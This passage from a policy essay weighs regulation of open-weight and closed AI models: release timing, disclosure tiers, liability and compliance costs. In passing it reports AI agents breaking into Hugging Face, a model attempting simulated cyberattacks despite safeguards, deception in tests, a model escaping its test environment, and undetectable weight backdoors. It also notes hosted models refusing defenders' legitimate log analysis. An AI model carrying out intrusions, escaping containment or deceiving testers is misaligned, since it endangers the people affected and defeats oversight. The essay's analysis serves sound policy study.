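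The last good chance to fix an open-weight model therefore comes before its weights are published. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Moonshot had four days left to act on the report before the planned publication date.

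Z.ai took longer to release its next model, GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai opened access more widely, and it published the weights only after safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff helped write. Tse and colleagues recommend setting a lower danger threshold for open release than for a hosted service, testing what a skilled attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, and removing hazardous material from the training data. Knowledge that a model never had is much harder to add by fine-tuning, though a user can still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

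The Fable 5 case makes closed control look less valuable than the timeline suggests. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the fault, but the government also let the model return with only one publicly known new filter.

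### What openness offers in return

The withdrawal of Fable 5 also shows why defenders of openness worry about research that depends on access someone else can cut off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and didn't give details of the government's concern. Researchers halfway through a study of Fable 5 lost access that night. With a copy of GLM-5.2, they could have continued for as long as they had the hardware. A week later, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) warned that regulators might restrict open models next, perhaps unintentionally.

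In July, Hugging Face had a more urgent reason to want its own model when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models, but the models' filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They needed the same permissiveness that had troubled CAISI. Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and developers could approve defenders in advance. But a company that first applies for approval during an attack may get it too late.

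Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, makes the broader case for open models. It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that a few closed models are single points of failure and that open models let many people look for weaknesses, as open-source software does.

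More examiners are more likely to find a fault. If each has a 10% chance of noticing it and they work independently, three will find it 27% of the time and 30 will find it 96% of the time. In practice, examiners often share the same tools and blind spots, so adding more helps less than this. Models are also harder to read than code, because nobody can read a model's behavior off its weights the way a programmer can see what a line of code is for. *Can Open Be Too Open?* cites work showing that someone could in theory plant a backdoor that no inspection of the weights would reveal. Many examiners are still better than few, but they provide less assurance for models than for software.

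### What has changed since 2024

The US government weighed these arguments after a public consultation that drew 332 comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. NTIA considered marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what closed models and other technology already make possible.

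NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them and promoting them. In its chapter on these options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries didn't follow. It chose monitoring, which meant the government would gather evidence, if necessary by compelling audits and disclosures from closed developers as well as open ones, and track how long open models took to match closed ones.

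That delay matters because it is roughly how long a closed developer can keep a new ability from attackers. In July 2026, UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports the institute's overall estimate of the delay for cyber abilities as four to seven months. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. After that, attackers can have similar abilities without any safeguards.

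NTIA's caution has held up fairly well. The agency expected that evidence of danger might appear only after a release, as happened with GLM-5.2. Its point about other countries is stronger now, since Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American ban would stop American developers from publishing weights, but it would not remove existing copies of GLM or Kimi. But monitoring an open model does little good if the results come after the weights are published, so governments would need to test these models while only the developer hosts them, as they did with Kimi K3.

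### Trade secrets and who should see them

Closed developers that accept scrutiny can keep their power to monitor and withdraw a model. Their main objection is that disclosure gives away secrets. NTIA accepted that compelled disclosure could expose proprietary information but didn't estimate the loss. Theft and copying are real risks, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show how much a company thinks it has to lose. But IBM disclosed nearly everything the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers and still sells its models. IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, though, so its example is a weaker guide to what OpenAI could safely publish.

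The objection is strongest for training methods and weakest for test results. A rival gains little from learning that a model failed a bias test, and the customers gain a lot. Lawmakers could therefore require different disclosures to different readers:

| Reader | What they would get | Reason to keep it from a wider group |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Test methods and results, known faults, incidents, and a description of anything removed | None, apart from details that would help attackers |
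| Vetted experts | Activations, versions without safeguards, searches of the training data | Misuse and copying |
| Government | Unreleased models, training plans, computing records, security failures | Value to rivals and hostile states |

Existing laws already do some of this. California's SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office rather than to the public, and the EU AI Act requires them to give technical documentation to the AI Office on request. The middle row is mostly missing from these laws, because neither gives independent experts a right to see anything the public can't.

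Companies would try to move embarrassing facts down the table. To discourage this, the law could make them justify to an outside party each item they withhold from the public, and set a date when the secrecy ends. Details of how a company trained a model may be worth protecting for a year, but much less so after the company has retired the model.

### Lawsuits over training data

If a developer publishes its training data, authors can search it for their books, and anyone can search it for their own address. *Can Open Be Too Open?* points out that copyright and privacy claims are harder to prove against a developer that keeps its data closed, so the more transparent company faces more legal risk. The paper reports that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. Developers who use only data they can publish may also build worse models, because owners of high-quality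 private data rarely agree to its release.

Part of what a company gives up by publishing its training data is protection from being held accountable. If it used pirated books, their authors ought to be able to find out. Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent lawsuits either. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, although it had never published its training data. But publishing a dataset can also hurt people who did nothing wrong by spreading their personal information further.

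Private searches like those of EleutherAI and ZKAudit avoid most of that harm, because an author would learn only whether the dataset contains a particular book. A "yes" might still lead to a lawsuit. The duty to answer would have to cover all large developers, including those that release weights but not data, so that it doesn't punish only honest companies.

### Costs for small developers

Many compliance costs are about as high for a small company as for a large one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that writing a safety framework, running the tests and hiring an auditor costs $2 million a year. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $20 million. Real investigations can be expensive. METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of credits, which a small developer couldn't easily give away. NTIA warned in 2024 that monitoring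 would burden smaller companies more.

Lawmakers usually respond with thresholds. SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU lets small companies give shorter lists of the websites they used. Sparing small companies paperwork is sensible, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. NTIA noted that people were already making sexual abuse images with models well below its report's cutoff of ten billion parameters. A small company could also fine-tune someone else's large model for hacking without reaching a threshold for revenue or training compute.

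It would be better to tie the expensive duties to what a model can do and keep the cheap ones for all developers. A short incident report costs even a small developer very little. A public institute could run the expensive tests for small developers whose models show dangerous abilities. Taxpayers would pay for this, but the institute would learn about models it might otherwise never see.

### The incentive not to look

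A company can report only the faults it knows about. If a test costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of revealing a fault whose disclosure would cost $50 million in lost sales, running it costs the company $11 million on average, while skipping it costs nothing until someone gets hurt. In the economic model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012), a duty to disclose gives consumers more of what firms already know, but it can also lead firms to find out less, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad news.

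SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can postpone it indefinitely. The law also doesn't require developers to report deception they find in tests designed to elicit it. This exemption removes a reason to avoid such tests, but it also lets developers withhold some alarming results from the state.

It would be hard to catch an AI company skipping a test to avoid learning about faults, so the case for worrying is mainly theoretical. Still, the remedies are easy enough to be worth adopting. Regulators can specify tests that every large developer must run, so that skipping one is also a violation. They can also be lenient toward companies that report their own faults. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for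 unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI companies could get similar treatment for faults they find and fix themselves, but not for ones they hid. Safe harbors also help, because a company gains less by avoiding tests when outsiders are free to look for faults.

### Trusting a chosen few

When only a small group sees the most sensitive evidence, readers outside the group have to trust its members' competence and honesty as well as the company's. Three examiners also lack much of the advantage that 30 would have, and they may overlook the same things if they all come from the same few organizations.

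A small group with deep access can still find things that a crowd without it can't. However many people had Claude's weights, they could not have discovered from them that Anthropic's private risk report was less definite than its public one. The choice is therefore partly between breadth and depth of scrutiny, and a good system needs both.

A second group working from the same evidence would make it easier to trust the few people given access, especially if a regulator appointed the group from critics the company would never invite. This would cost more and give thieves another target, but a single trusted evaluator is a single point of failure, the same kind of weakness that Microsoft complains about in its letter when it discusses closed models.

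### Paperwork that passes for safety

Documents can also reassure people more than they should. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that companies' safety frameworks are closer to security than to safety. Security means enforcing an owner's rules, such as those on which requests a model must refuse. Safety, in the international standard Singhal cites, means freedom from risk that is intolerable by society's values. A developer that selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards can follow its framework fully and still leave people outside the company in danger. In Singhal's view, laws that require companies to publish and follow these frameworks reinforce the problem.

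This criticism is fair about what the documents prove, but it goes too far if it implies they are useless. Singhal makes a claim about definitions and leaves open how well the frameworks work. A watchdog can hold a company even to a self-serving framework, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. The danger is that a legislator will see a long document and conclude someone has checked it.

One remedy is to state prominently who verified each claim, or that nobody did. Singhal also wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions. For example, "The model escaped its test environment" sounds like an accident, while "A manager approved a test with the filters off and an untested connection to the internet" would give a regulator someone to question.

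### Should closed developers have to disprove harm?

Singhal also proposes that the law hold companies that stay closed accountable for every reported effect of their models, unless they can show that the model didn't cause the harm. A developer that registered its training and inference practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognized standard. The proposal takes up one paragraph and gives no evidence about how it would work.

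Requiring developers to produce evidence about their closed models addresses a real imbalance. Suppose a closed hiring model rejects an applicant, who suspects that their name was the reason. The applicant has only a rejection letter, while the developer has the weights and perhaps the logs, and could rerun the CV under a different name in seconds. It is reasonable to expect the developer to produce that evidence. Singhal notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

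Liability could also reduce a firm's incentive to avoid looking for risks. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for any harm its product does, whether or not it was careless, gains nothing by hiding a risk and would rather find a fault early than pay for the damage later.

But "every effect that is reported" is far too broad. If only one user in 100,000 made a claim each year, a service with a billion users would face 10,000 claims, some of them mistaken or dishonest. To prove that its model didn't cause a harm, the company might have to keep every conversation for years, which would harm its users' privacy. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Singhal's main argument, that many people share responsibility for what a model does. For example, an employer who ignores the instructions for a hiring tool may be more at fault than the developer.

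The effect on openness depends on what counts as "closed". If companies could escape the heavier burden just by publishing the weights, they would have a reason to release dangerous models that they could never withdraw. Singhal's exemption avoids this because it depends on registering practices, but registration could easily become the kind of paperwork that Singhal criticizes.

European law has narrower versions of the idea. If a rejected job applicant shows facts that suggest racial discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not discrimination.

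A similar rule for AI could require a claimant to show first that the model was involved and plausibly caused the harm. The developer would then have to give a court-appointed expert the model version, any logs it has and its earlier test results, or the court would no longer resolve doubts in its favor. This would work for a closed service because one company holds most of the evidence. It would do little for someone harmed by a modified copy of an open-weight model if whoever ran it is unknown and kept no logs.
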